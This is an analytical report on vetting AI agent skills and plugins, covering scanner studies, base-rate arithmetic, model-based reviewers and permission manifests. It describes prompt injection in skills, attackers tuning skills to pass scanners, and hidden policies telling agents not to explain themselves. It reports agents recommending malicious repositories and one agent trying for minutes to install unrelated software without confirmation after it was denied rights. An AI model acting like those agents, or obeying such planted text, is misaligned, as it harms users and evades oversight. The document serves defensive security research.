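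After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily, allows changes that pass automated checks and holds back any it flags. A plugin made only of skills needs no test cases. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says OpenAI "does not vet or certify" servers that companies connect for themselves, although it does block known malicious domains and screen what those servers send. OpenAI also advises companies to evaluate third-party skills carefully before use.

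Anthropic and OpenAI don't report in their developer guidance how many harmful submissions their checks catch or miss, so an outsider can list the checks but can't estimate p_i.

Much more is known about ClawHub. Its first checks, in February 2026, relied on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's language model classified as benign, put warnings on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned every skill daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned at the time that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

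By June, ClawHub had two more scanners. One used static analysis, searching the files for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands, without running them. The other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and behaviour that doesn't match the skill's stated purpose. ClawScan, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then weighed the results from all three scanners along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and gave a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

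The two large studies of ClawHub's scanners both cover the June version of the pipeline, which has since changed. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's own analysis, but no longer VirusTotal. Users see a status such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. A publishing tool that does only what it claims can still be rated Review with medium risk.

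### Scanners that flag different skills

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA and so were studying their employers' tools, compared three scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills, taken from ClawHub on 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner marked it suspicious or malicious. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the directory, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. The researchers had expected substantial overlap. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

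The disagreement between scanners is less serious than it sounds, because most of it comes from SkillSpector, which reports any large capability, while VirusTotal and static analysis look for something narrower. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.8% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for static analysis. Of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. ClawHub treats SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't block skills because of them.

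Which scanner flagged more skills also depends on ClawScan's final verdict. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Of the 25,504 classified as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. Koc and colleagues say this is because antivirus engines look for known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector examines what the instructions would let an agent do. One of the suspicious skills, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, is a remote control for Roku televisions. It does what it claims, but it can also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description doesn't make clear.

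These figures can't show which scanner was right. A language model produces ClawScan's verdict after receiving the three scanners' results, so some of its agreement with VirusTotal comes from having seen VirusTotal's result. The 50 malicious verdicts for skills that no scanner had flagged matter more to the platform's case. ClawScan based those on evidence such as each skill's source and moderation history, most of which a user reading the folder would not have.

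Xiong and Zhang, at Monash University in Australia, did the comparison with human judgement that Koc and colleagues had left for later. In their June crawl, 61,990 listings had a usable result from all three scanners they examined: static analysis, VirusTotal and one based on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38%. Here too, a flag meant either suspicious or malicious, and nearly all the flags were for suspicious listings. The language-model scanner marked 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious.

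To check the scanners' results, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files they could reproduce exactly, so they kept only listings whose current version matched, file for file, a copy archived in March. This left 276 cases, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of them. Two people with five and seven years of experience in software security read and labelled a sample of 180 independently, without seeing the scanner results, and then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 of the 180.

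In this study, a human flag meant that the skill raised a definite concern that deserved human review, for instance about privacy, integrity or money. It did not mean that the skill was malicious. A sensitive capability did not by itself justify a flag if the skill disclosed it and had adequate safeguards. The results below are weighted to represent the pool of 276.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of its flags that the humans upheld |
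|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.5% | 50.7% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.6% | 74.8% |

The humans were looking for a wider range of problems than an antivirus engine can recognise, such as a skill that uploads notes without saying so. VirusTotal's 25% therefore doesn't mean that it misses three-quarters of malware. But a user who sees a clean result probably assumes it rules out these problems too, and the humans wanted to flag 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged.

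Adding more scanners helped little. Xiong and Zhang don't report a combined rate, but their figures imply that a platform acting on a flag from any of the three scanners would have had a sensitivity of about 65%, against 61% for the language model alone. Its false positive rate would have risen from about 19% to 31%. Koc and colleagues are right that different scanners cover different risks, but pooling their flags adds many more false alarms for a few extra catches, so something has to weigh the evidence, as ClawScan is meant to do.

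The pool is less than 0.5% of the listings, and requiring an unchanged version excluded anything new or recently updated. The percentages could easily differ for the rest of ClawHub. The study is still the best evidence on these scanners, because the readers didn't know the scanners' results.

### Checking the surroundings

Some of the evidence a scanner needs is outside the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues cleared all but 15 of 2,887 flagged cases by having a language model check whether each skill fitted the software project around it. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks alarming in isolation, but it makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. The model read parts of the skill, the project's introductory file and up to three other files, and compared their purpose and code. Two researchers then checked 20 of the projects, chosen at random. Two had disappeared, and both researchers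 judged the other 18 benign.

A platform could run such a check on 65,000 skills for about $630, or roughly one cent each. The result is encouraging about false alarms, but it doesn't show what share of malicious skills the check would catch, since Holzbauer and colleagues had no confirmed set of malicious skills to test against. They also warn that a capable attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a bad skill. ClawHub would first have to ask publishers to link a project to each skill.

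The detection tool MalSkills combines fixed rules with a language model and traces how data moves between a skill's files. Its makers ran it on 150,108 skills, and it flagged 620. Two of the makers read all 620, with a third settling disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, all of which already scanned their listings. The directories hadn't yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared, so the count of 400 depends on the judgement of the tool's makers, who benefit from a higher count. But they didn't confirm the other 220 flagged skills, which suggests they weren't approving everything.

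An academic team with one tool found 262 malicious skills across seven directories in a single pass. This is evidence that the platforms performed poorly in early 2026, but it also supports giving them the job of vetting. The directories could run the same tool on every upload and delete what it finds, while the researchers could only report the skills and wait for the directories to act.

### False alarms when malice is rare

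MalSkills also shows why accuracy on a test set can mislead. In a test of 200 skills, half of them malicious, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. Malicious skills make up far less than half of a real directory, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the skills it flagged there would be good ones.

If 1 in 300 of 65,000 skills is malicious, there are about 217 malicious skills and 64,783 harmless ones. That rate is close to ClawScan's 206 in 67,453, though no human has confirmed those verdicts. A scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 195 of the malicious skills and 3,240 of the harmless ones, so about 17 of every 18 flags would be false alarms.

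If the platform blocks everything the scanner flags, it will block more than 3,000 honest publishers to stop 195 dishonest listings. If it shows the flags to users as warnings, users will soon learn to ignore them because nearly all are wrong, much as they learn to approve permission prompts.

Having people read the flagged skills works better. At 20 minutes each, the 3,435 flagged skills take about 1,150 hours to read, against 21,700 for the whole directory. That is eight months of work for one person, which a small organisation can manage. The scanner missed 22 malicious skills and the readers will miss some more, but the platform has cut the reading by 95% while keeping nine in ten of the malicious skills in the set to be read. A user who wants ten skills can't get this saving, because they don't have a large set to narrow down.

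A lower false positive rate would help much more than a higher sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add 22 true detections and leave all 3,240 false alarms. When MalSkills ran on real directories, its makers rejected 220 of its flags, about 0.15% of the skills scanned, compared with 5% on its test. At 0.15%, the 65,000-skill directory would have about 97 false alarms, fewer than the true ones. However, nobody knows what share of the malicious skills in those directories MalSkills missed, and a scanner can always reduce its false alarms by flagging fewer skills.

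The result also depends on the rate of 1 malicious skill in 300. During ClawHavoc, when Koi found about one skill in eight to be malicious, about 72% of the skills flagged by the same scanner would have been malicious. Aggressive blocking therefore makes more sense during a campaign than in a quiet month, and the platform is the party that can tell when a campaign is under way.

### The power to refuse

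People who distrust gatekeepers can point to rules that have reasons behind them but little to do with safety. In its *Plugin guidelines*, OpenAI asks developers to offer something that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex don't already do themselves. OpenAI controls what those products do, so it can add a feature that makes similar plugins break the rule. It also refuses plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service, and doesn't let plugins sell subscriptions or other digital goods, although selling subscriptions doesn't make a plugin malware.

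Other refusals are about safety but still override users who have weighed the risk. Anthropic doesn't normally allow software into its directories if it transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users. Somebody who wants an agent to shop with a $50 prepaid card will have to find the software outside those directories.

The usual reply is that people can still use a tool that a directory refuses to list. Anthropic points out that users who have a connector's web address can add it themselves, whether or not it is in the directory. OpenAI won't list plugins with scripts that run automatically at set points in a session, but developers can still distribute those plugins for people to install by hand in the Codex desktop program. A developer whose tool is mistakenly refused therefore loses an audience, but people who already know they want the tool can still get it.

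This is a good reply as long as users can still install extensions from outside the platform's directory. It would fail if makers of agent hosts allowed extensions only from their own directories, as Apple long did with iPhone apps. It is also less reassuring for unknown developers, whose main difficulty is being found. Platforms could fairly easily state whether they refused each extension for safety or business reasons, so that outsiders can see how often they use their safety powers for business purposes.

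Platforms also control much of the evidence about themselves. While Xiong and Zhang were working, ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible, and the text of user comments disappeared from its site. They don't say that anyone meant to obstruct research, and OpenClaw published its scanner results for tens of thousands of skills around the same time. But if platforms do the vetting, outsiders need enough access to find the skills that platforms miss.

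### The cost to small developers

The comparison of 333 hours with 20 minutes left out the developers' time. For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI asks for proof of identity, a privacy policy, a support contact, a demonstration account with sample data, eight test cases and a video. A software company already has most of this, but someone who built a tool for their chess club probably doesn't, and may decide to share it only with the club.

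Developers' time belongs in c_i, whoever does the checking. If each submission takes four hours to prepare, 65,000 submissions take developers 260,000 hours, twelve times what the platform spends reading them. That is still far less than the 20 million hours users would spend if they read a skill for 20 minutes before each of ClawHub's 62 million downloads. But developers would have to spend their hours filling in forms, while users were never going to do all that reading. Nobody's figures include the tools that never appear because of the forms.

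False alarms add to the burden. In the base-rate example, about 3,240 harmless skills are flagged, and their authors may have to explain themselves or watch people avoid their work. OpenClaw can lift a hold once it confirms a false positive, and OpenAI has an appeal process, but appeals take time and a hobbyist may not bother.

Platforms do best to ask developers for less at first, as Anthropic does with Community connectors. They can reasonably ask for a video once a skill has 80,000 users, but don't need one when it has only eight. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem too, since its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* describes changes meant to reduce avoidable failures and repeated reviews. The drawback of light initial checks is that early users take more of the risk, as they also do when platforms read popular skills first.

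### What a badge is worth

Steinberger's advice to use one's brain made it clear that users had to check skills themselves. A badge can lead them to believe that someone else has checked a skill properly when the review was shallow. On ClawHub in June, 99.5% of listings had at least one automated review status, while 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so visitors had little information about most skills' safety besides the automated result. OpenClaw tells people that a Pass doesn't replace their own judgement, but users who can judge a skill themselves have little need for a Pass.

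No study here measured whether badges make users careless. But users may not be very careful to begin with, since few people paid attention to Android's permissions or refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. If most people install without reading, with or without a badge, then a badge that removes some bad skills is a gain even if it makes the few careful readers less careful.

The size of the gain depends on the scanner. In the base-rate example, the chance that a skill is malicious falls from 1 in 300 before the scan to about 1 in 2,800 among those that pass. People would have to install more than nine times as many skills to be as exposed as before. But with a sensitivity of 25% and a false positive rate of 15%, roughly VirusTotal's figures against Xiong and Zhang's broader standard, the chance only falls to about 1 in 340. A badge based on that scan would be of little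 use, and users could cancel the benefit by being even slightly less careful.

The wording of labels also matters. Anthropic's "Verified" is a poor name for a test of whether tools work, because a user worried about theft is likely to read it as reassurance about theft. The checkmark appears next to the connector's name, but the explanation is on a help page. ClawHub's separation of audit status from risk level is better, since it can show that a skill is honest but powerful. Xiong and Zhang want directories to also show which version was reviewed, when, and whether the review was a metadata check, an automated scan or done by a person.

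## The case for models that check their own extensions

A directory's badge covers only what that directory lists. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents cope with hostile skills, notes that people also install skills from GitHub, shared folders and copies of marketplaces, which aren't consistently scanned. But however a skill reaches the machine, a language model has to read it before the agent can use it. If that model, or another alongside it, vetted the skill, the check would also cover skills that no platform has checked.

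Models are also suited to checking skills because most of the harm in malicious skills is in the prose. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses fixed rules and statistics but no language model. In a test on 266 malicious skills, most of them made for the study by planting attacks in real ones, the scanner caught 93% of the skills that sent data to an outsider, but only five of the 12 prompt injections and none of the 11 skills that damaged files on the user's computer. Cleanup tools also delete folders, and a rule about the delete command can't determine whether a particular folder should be deleted. A model can at least take the skill's purpose into account.

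A model can also check extensions quickly. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 27 seconds per skill for a reviewer built on a model small enough to run locally. At that speed, one machine could review 2,000 new versions in about 15 hours, work that would occupy more than 80 human readers for a day.

Unlike a directory, the agent's model has the user's request. If somebody asked for a summary of a video, a skill that opens their saved passwords is suspicious however it is described. The request is also one of the few pieces of evidence that the attacker didn't write. The agent is still running when the skill is used, so it can catch behaviour that wasn't visible in the files. The case is stronger for skills than for an MCP server on its developer's machine, where the model sees only the tools' descriptions and what they return.

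### Four ways to use a model

The simplest arrangement is for the working agent to read a skill before installing it. The agent downloads the folder without running anything, reads the instructions and scripts, and compares them with what the user wants. It then installs the skill, declines, or asks the user. ClawHub has a skill called Skill Vetter that gives agents a procedure for this, but it also comes from a stranger and needs vetting itself. Comparing a skill with the user's request is useful, but by the time the agent decides, the stranger's text is in the same context (the text a model works from) as the user's instructions, and the agent already has tools and credentials.

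A separate model can instead review the skill in a fresh context, much as ClawScan does for ClawHub. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a public leaderboard that works this way. Software fetches the skill, splits it into labelled parts, such as instructions, code and configuration, and sends these to a model with a fixed prompt that contains the scoring rules. The model returns a list of problems, a set of risk scores and a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Nothing in the skill runs during the review. The researchers haven't compared the confidence figures with how often the verdicts are right, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such verdicts are correct.

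In another arrangement, a model monitors the agent's actions. When the agent is about to run a command or upload a file, the host pauses and sends the proposed action to the monitor, which allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Claude Code's auto mode is an example. Judging a concrete action is often easier than judging pages of prose about what might happen. But the monitor has to decide quickly, and a theft can consist of several steps that each look ordinary.

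The developer can also train the working model to resist hostile instructions. In one method, the developer collects pairs of responses to text that contains a planted instruction. One response follows the instruction and the other sticks to the user's task, and the developer trains the model to prefer the second. Users then get the protection without doing anything at installation.

This training suits web pages better than skills. An agent that reads a web page for information can treat any command on it as suspect. But *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that a skill consists of commands, and a malicious skill may only add a few more. A model that ignored all instructions from strangers couldn't use skills. Most of the original problem would remain, because the developer would have to teach the model which instructions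 serve the user.

### A reviewer that reads the attacker's text

The main objection is that a model has to read a skill to judge it, and the skill's author may have written some of the text to influence the reviewer. Language models don't reliably distinguish text they should assess from text they should obey, so a careful attacker can sometimes get a hostile skill judged safe. Because copies of one model make the same mistakes, a skill that gets past one copy will get past the copies on everyone else's machines.

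A reviewer has to read some of a skill to check it, but needn't read all of it. Etteib and colleagues run the whole skill through a very small model and measure which passages get the most attention, meaning the weight the model gives to each part of the text. A larger model then judges only the top five passages. This limits how much of the attacker's text the larger model reads, but the passages it does read are the ones most likely to be hostile.

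The premise about obeying is strongest for the working agent. Chen and colleagues explain that agent hosts typically present a skill's text as though the user had typed it, with a direction to follow it carefully, so the model has little to help it distinguish what the skill's author wants from what the user wants. Guo and colleagues found a skill on ClawHub that opened with a policy forbidding the agent to explain what it was doing. An agent that obeys such a policy is no longer much of a check. These attacks are still rare. Only 12 of the 703 real malicious skills Guo and colleagues collected targeted the agent's goals or instructions, while most delivered malware.

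A separate reviewer is in a better position, because its prompt can present the skill as evidence to examine. It can still do worse when the attack is all prose, as three scanners that use language models did in Guo and colleagues' tests. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks in code but 75% of those in instructions alone. Cisco's Skill Scanner fell from 97% to 83%, while a scanner from the software company Sentry dropped only slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

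However, those hostile instructions targeted the agent that would run the skill, not the scanner. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), another comparison of scanners, states that its results don't measure deliberate evasion either. An attacker who knows which scanner a directory uses can revise a skill until it passes, so scanners probably detect careful attackers' skills at lower rates than those published.

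The premise about copies is only partly right. A thousand copies of one model, given the same prompt and text, will mostly agree, whereas a thousand people reading a skill make different mistakes, and one of them may notice what the rest missed. But a model's errors also depend on how the text is presented. Etteib and colleagues used the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on complete skills and on the five selected passages. Of 131 skills that people confirmed as malicious, the judge caught 81 from the complete text and 109 from the passages, but only 59 both ways. Varying the model or the presentation therefore makes errors less uniform, though each extra check also brings more false alarms. One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who learns of a mistake can correct it in every copy.

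### A reviewer with nothing to steal

One answer to the objection is to give the reviewer no tools and no secrets. It can then only return a verdict, so a hostile skill that misleads it can't make it email anybody's files or delete anything. This is safer than having the working agent read the skill while it has access to the user's credentials.

But the attacker mainly wants the reviewer to call the skill safe. Once it does, the working agent loads the same text with access to all its tools, and the theft happens at that stage. Etteib and colleagues make a similar point about CaMeL, a design in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text and can pass back only narrow answers. This works for a web page because the planner never has to obey the page, but a skill is useful only if its instructions reach the model that acts.

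A reviewer without tools also has less evidence. For instance, it couldn't have inspected the ClawHavoc malware, which was outside the skill folder. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, address this by having an agent try out the skill in a sandbox without real credentials. The agent runs the safe parts, skips anything dangerous and records what the skill requested. A model then judges the skill with access to those records.

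The sandbox records made a large difference. Truong-Le and colleagues tested detection on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. They measured results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most bad items and most of its flags are right. A model that read only the skill's content scored 0.70. Adding the records raised this to 0.85, and adding a rule-based scanner's findings raised it to 0.89. A reviewer can therefore have useful tools at little risk if they run in a disposable environment, though one short run can't rule out behaviour that starts later.

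How much harm a fooled reviewer model can do depends largely on what a verdict of "safe" allows. If the extension still has to run in a monitored sandbox, the user is no worse off than with no reviewer. But if the verdict triggers automatic installation or turns off permission prompts, an attacker gains by fooling the model, so it is much safer to use the verdict to remove access than to grant it.

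### What the benchmarks found

Guo and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. Their benchmark, MalSkillBench, has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, and sandbox runs confirmed that each of those worked. The other malicious skills are the 703 real ones and a few from scanners' own test suites. The harmless skills are among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Ou and colleagues later used the same benchmark to test their own reviewer, SkillLite.

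Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested 100 skills from ClawHub in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, the June study behind the SkillVetBench leaderboard. They had a model read each skill, then ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox. The table also includes Truong-Le and colleagues' tests, Etteib and colleagues' laboratory test and, for comparison, Chen and colleagues' rule-based scanner. Some of the false positive rates are calculated from the published counts.

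| Study | Malicious / harmless skills | Checker and model | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | Sentry, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | Cisco, with GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4-mini | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | VirusTotal, many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
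| Ou and colleagues | 3,944 / 4,000 | SkillLite, with the small model Gemma 4 | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 78 / 22 | SkillVetBench, with a model as judge | 100% | 0% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | Cisco, with the small model Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | Model with scanner findings and sandbox records | 85% | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 266 / 2,000 | SkillsMetric, fixed rules and no model | 62.4% | About 5% |
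| Etteib and colleagues | 21 / 120 | Attention, then DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.4% | 0% |

Rows with different samples can't be compared directly, because some samples are much harder than others. Within Guo and colleagues' sample, though, the scanners that use models clearly catch more and raise far more false alarms. In the earlier example of a directory with 65,000 skills, 217 of them malicious, Sentry's scanner would catch about 213 and wrongly flag some 15,000 harmless ones, while SkillLite would catch about 189 and wrongly flag a far more manageable 3,300.

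VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, more than AI-Infra-Guard's 74.0%, despite its very poor results in the table. It did well on them because most real attacks so far have delivered known kinds of malware. Guo and colleagues also found many of these skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had had a chance to learn about them. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which relied heavily on VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's tiny false positive rate is partly due to how the researchers chose the sample. Models therefore have an advantage mostly against attacks that are still rare.

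SkillVetBench's perfect score is hard to believe. The sandbox confirmed harmful behaviour in only six of the 78 malicious skills, and the other 72 were rated suspicious. When Hossain and colleagues tried four models as the judge, the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. If they used the same 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones. One of their worked examples, a skill that passes on users' text without checking it, looks more careless than malicious.

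Adding a model doesn't always help, either. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills without its language model and wrongly flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With a small model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and wrongly flagged 40 harmless ones. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) tested a version of an OpenClaw scanner with a model as judge on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, and the scanner flagged almost all 100. Testing the skills while they ran gave the best overall accuracy in that study.

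Low false positive rates are possible inside a working agent. *SkillGate* (2026), which describes a detector for skill files in coding agents, reports 17 false alarms on 1,500 harmless files, or 1.1%. Only three of those were severe enough to block a skill. A developer could tolerate that many false alarms, though the detector missed 23% of the malicious files.

### A scan of 134,934 skills

Etteib and colleagues also ran their detector on 134,934 skills from the directories LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. They estimated the judge's cost at $34, compared with $76 for reading every skill in full. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a directory to list skills that no model has looked at.

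Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security tools with both legitimate and malicious uses, found 27 to be false alarms, and couldn't agree on the remaining 121. Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of the flags were right, but this counts only the malicious skills and the clear false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all those reviewed. A model's confident verdict on the disputed skills deserves little trust if two people with years of security experience can't settle a third of the cases after reading the whole skill.

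The scan did find skills that users could easily install by mistake. In 82 of the 131, the author had hidden the attack behind a useful function. One was presented as a tool for preparing a software project for deployment, but it also collected every file likely to contain credentials and uploaded them without the user's permission. The detector caught 68 of these disguised skills, while the same judge caught only 37 when given their full text, apparently because the few malicious lines were surrounded by long stretches of ordinary documentation.

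Its true sensitivity is lower than those figures suggest, because they leave out the malicious skills that both methods missed, and nobody knows how many there were. It caught 11 of 21 in the laboratory test. Reading every passage caught 10, so most of the benefit in that test was lower cost.

### Asking the right question

The result also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, October 2026) examines lines in skills that reduce human oversight, such as an instruction to go ahead without asking the user. Most of these lines are there for convenience and aren't attacks, but they remove a check that might stop one. About one in 17 of the 1.53 million English skills collected from GitHub contained at least one such line, and 70% of the lines applied unconditionally.

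Sanko and Tian tested Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, both using GPT-5.4, on 400 lines, 61 of which reduced oversight. SkillSpector caught 46% of those 61 lines, and 27% of its flags were right. Cisco's scanner caught 15%, and 39% of its flags were right. When Sanko and Tian gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked it directly about oversight, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were right. The scanners also flagged lines that protect the user. For example, one of SkillSpector's rules flagged an instruction not to approve things automatically.

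What the model was asked to look for made more difference than which model was used. With the researchers' definitions, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.65 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56. The existing scanners scored at most 0.36, even when they used GPT-5.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scanners, since they look for attacks, and the same researchers wrote both the definitions and the answers used for scoring. It shows that a clean scan is little evidence about problems the scanner wasn't looking for, but it doesn't show that asking a better question would improve the detection of malicious skills by as much.

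Ou and colleagues have better evidence on malicious skills. In their system, software first collects suspicious behaviour from the files. A small model then works out what the skill is supposed to do and judges whether that purpose justifies the behaviour. In all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets, this beat simply asking the model for a verdict. On one test set, removing the step about purpose cut sensitivity from 96% to 29%.

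In that system, however, the purpose comes from SKILL.md, which the attacker wrote. If the file describes the skill as a backup service, uploading files matches its stated purpose. The working agent could judge the skill against the user's request instead, which may be the strongest argument for giving it some role in vetting. The scanner tests above mostly don't include a user's request, so they can't show how much it would help.

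The choice of model still matters. In Hossain and colleagues' test, results ranged from 35% to 95% across four models, all of them small or fairly old. A weak model may do badly whatever it is asked, and even a capable one misses a lot when asked the wrong question.

### Agents that recommend and obey bad extensions

An agent that vets extensions may also be the one that found them. The security company Island uncovered about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign it calls FakeGit, which peaked in April 2026. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers, according to thenote.app's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories*. Some imitated connections to Gmail and WhatsApp. The attackers didn't have to send anybody a link, because an agent looking for a tool could find a repository, rely on its introductory file and pass the instructions on to the user.

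Island watched Claude Code do part of this. Claude Code searched the web, followed results through an MCP marketplace and GitHub, and opened one harmless repository and one from the campaign. It recommended the harmless one but presented the malicious one as a legitimate alternative. A single trial is little evidence of how often this happens, but the result is still a worrying sign for having the working agent vet its own extensions. An agent that takes a repository's description at face value when recommending it may well do the same when checking it.

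Agents also trust outdated documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references nobody had claimed in llms.txt files on 120 web domains. These files tell language models how to use a website or product, so an attacker who claimed such a reference could get agents to install malware. The researchers' tracking code showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had installed software this way inside corporate networks. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Alon Hertz, who says that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the documents either.

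Models can also invent the name of something to install. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that researchers found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to "HalluSquatting", an attack that exploits such errors. A reviewer that only compares an extension with its description wouldn't detect that the user wanted a different one.

Chen and colleagues tested how models behave once a hostile skill is running, using a sandbox with fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the danger in 69% of 150 trials but refused outright in only about 11%. The researchers counted a model as aware of the danger if its output contained words such as "malicious" or "warning", which is a lenient test. Claude leaked a fake credential once, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked one in 12 of 236 trials, though on a different mix of attacks. Both models are older than those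 most people now use. The leaks matter more than the mentions of danger, and they suggest that a model often avoids the worst outcome without firmly rejecting the skill.

In a more troubling run, Hossain and colleagues installed a ClawHub skill called "update", which claimed to keep other skills up to date, in an OpenClaw sandbox with Claude Sonnet as the model. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had both marked the skill suspicious. When the researchers asked a routine question about versions, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program without asking for confirmation. It kept trying for seven minutes after the sandbox denied it administrator rights. On a machine that granted those rights freely, the installation could have succeeded.

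Here, two scanners had given useful warnings, but the agent never received them. A host could fix this with fairly little effort by looking up a skill's scan results before loading it and refusing to run a suspicious one until the user agrees. The model would then also have one more piece of evidence that came from someone other than the attacker.

### Who answers for the verdict

Calling a model responsible for approving a bad skill doesn't settle whether its developer or its operator should answer for the mistake. The developer trained the model, and the operator, meaning whoever runs the review, chose it and put it in charge of the decision. The model itself can't pay compensation, and banning it from reviewing skills wouldn't teach it anything.

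The operator makes most of the choices that the benchmarks measure. It writes the question put to the model, decides whether the model can see the results of a sandbox run, and sets how suspicious a skill must be before the system acts. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, two systems with the same sensitivity checked the same 60 harmless skills, and one wrongly flagged 40 while the other wrongly flagged five. An operator that picks the worse design can't reasonably blame the model's developer. The developer is better placed to answer for a model that obeys a planted instruction despite a clear prompt, since only the developer can retrain it. How a court would divide the loss is a separate question.

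Anthropic both develops and operates Claude Code's auto mode, and users can hold the company to the results it published from the test with paid testers. OpenClaw users who pick a cheap model may get a much weaker reviewer without knowing it. The host's maker could test the models it supports and say which are good enough to vet skills.

Operators should also record which model gave each verdict, as the SkillVetBench leaderboard does. A verdict from a model that flags 35% of skills means something different from a verdict from one that flags 95%. Without the record, operators also couldn't tell which skills to recheck after finding a fault in a model.

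## The case for dividing the work

Several parties could have prevented the credential theft in ClawHavoc, where a fake weather skill sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address. The platform could have detected the address, the agent host could have blocked access to the file, the model could have flagged that a forecast didn't need it, and the user could have stored credentials elsewhere. Any one of these steps would have been enough, even without perfect vetting.

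Supporters of dividing the work would give each party the part it is best placed to do. The developer signs the extension and declares what it needs. The platform screens uploads and removes bad ones, the agent host enforces limits, and the model checks for instructions that don't fit the user's request. The user or employer decides what to expose. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a security nonprofit, takes this view and warns that "no single control is sufficient". The conflicting results from ClawHub's scanners are another reason to use several checks.

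Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. A scanner that uses a language model and the agent that runs the skill both read SKILL.md, so one well-written lie in it could mislead both. A sandbox blocks access to the same files regardless of what SKILL.md contains.

### Permission manifests

A permission manifest is a machine-readable list of what an extension needs. In the format OWASP proposes for skills, the manifest specifies the exact files a skill may read or change, the web domains it may contact, and whether it may run shell commands. A weather skill's manifest might allow one forecasting service and no private files. If the host enforced this manifest, the skill couldn't read the configuration file. If the skill's author added the file to the manifest, a reviewer would have an obvious reason to ask why a weather skill needs it.

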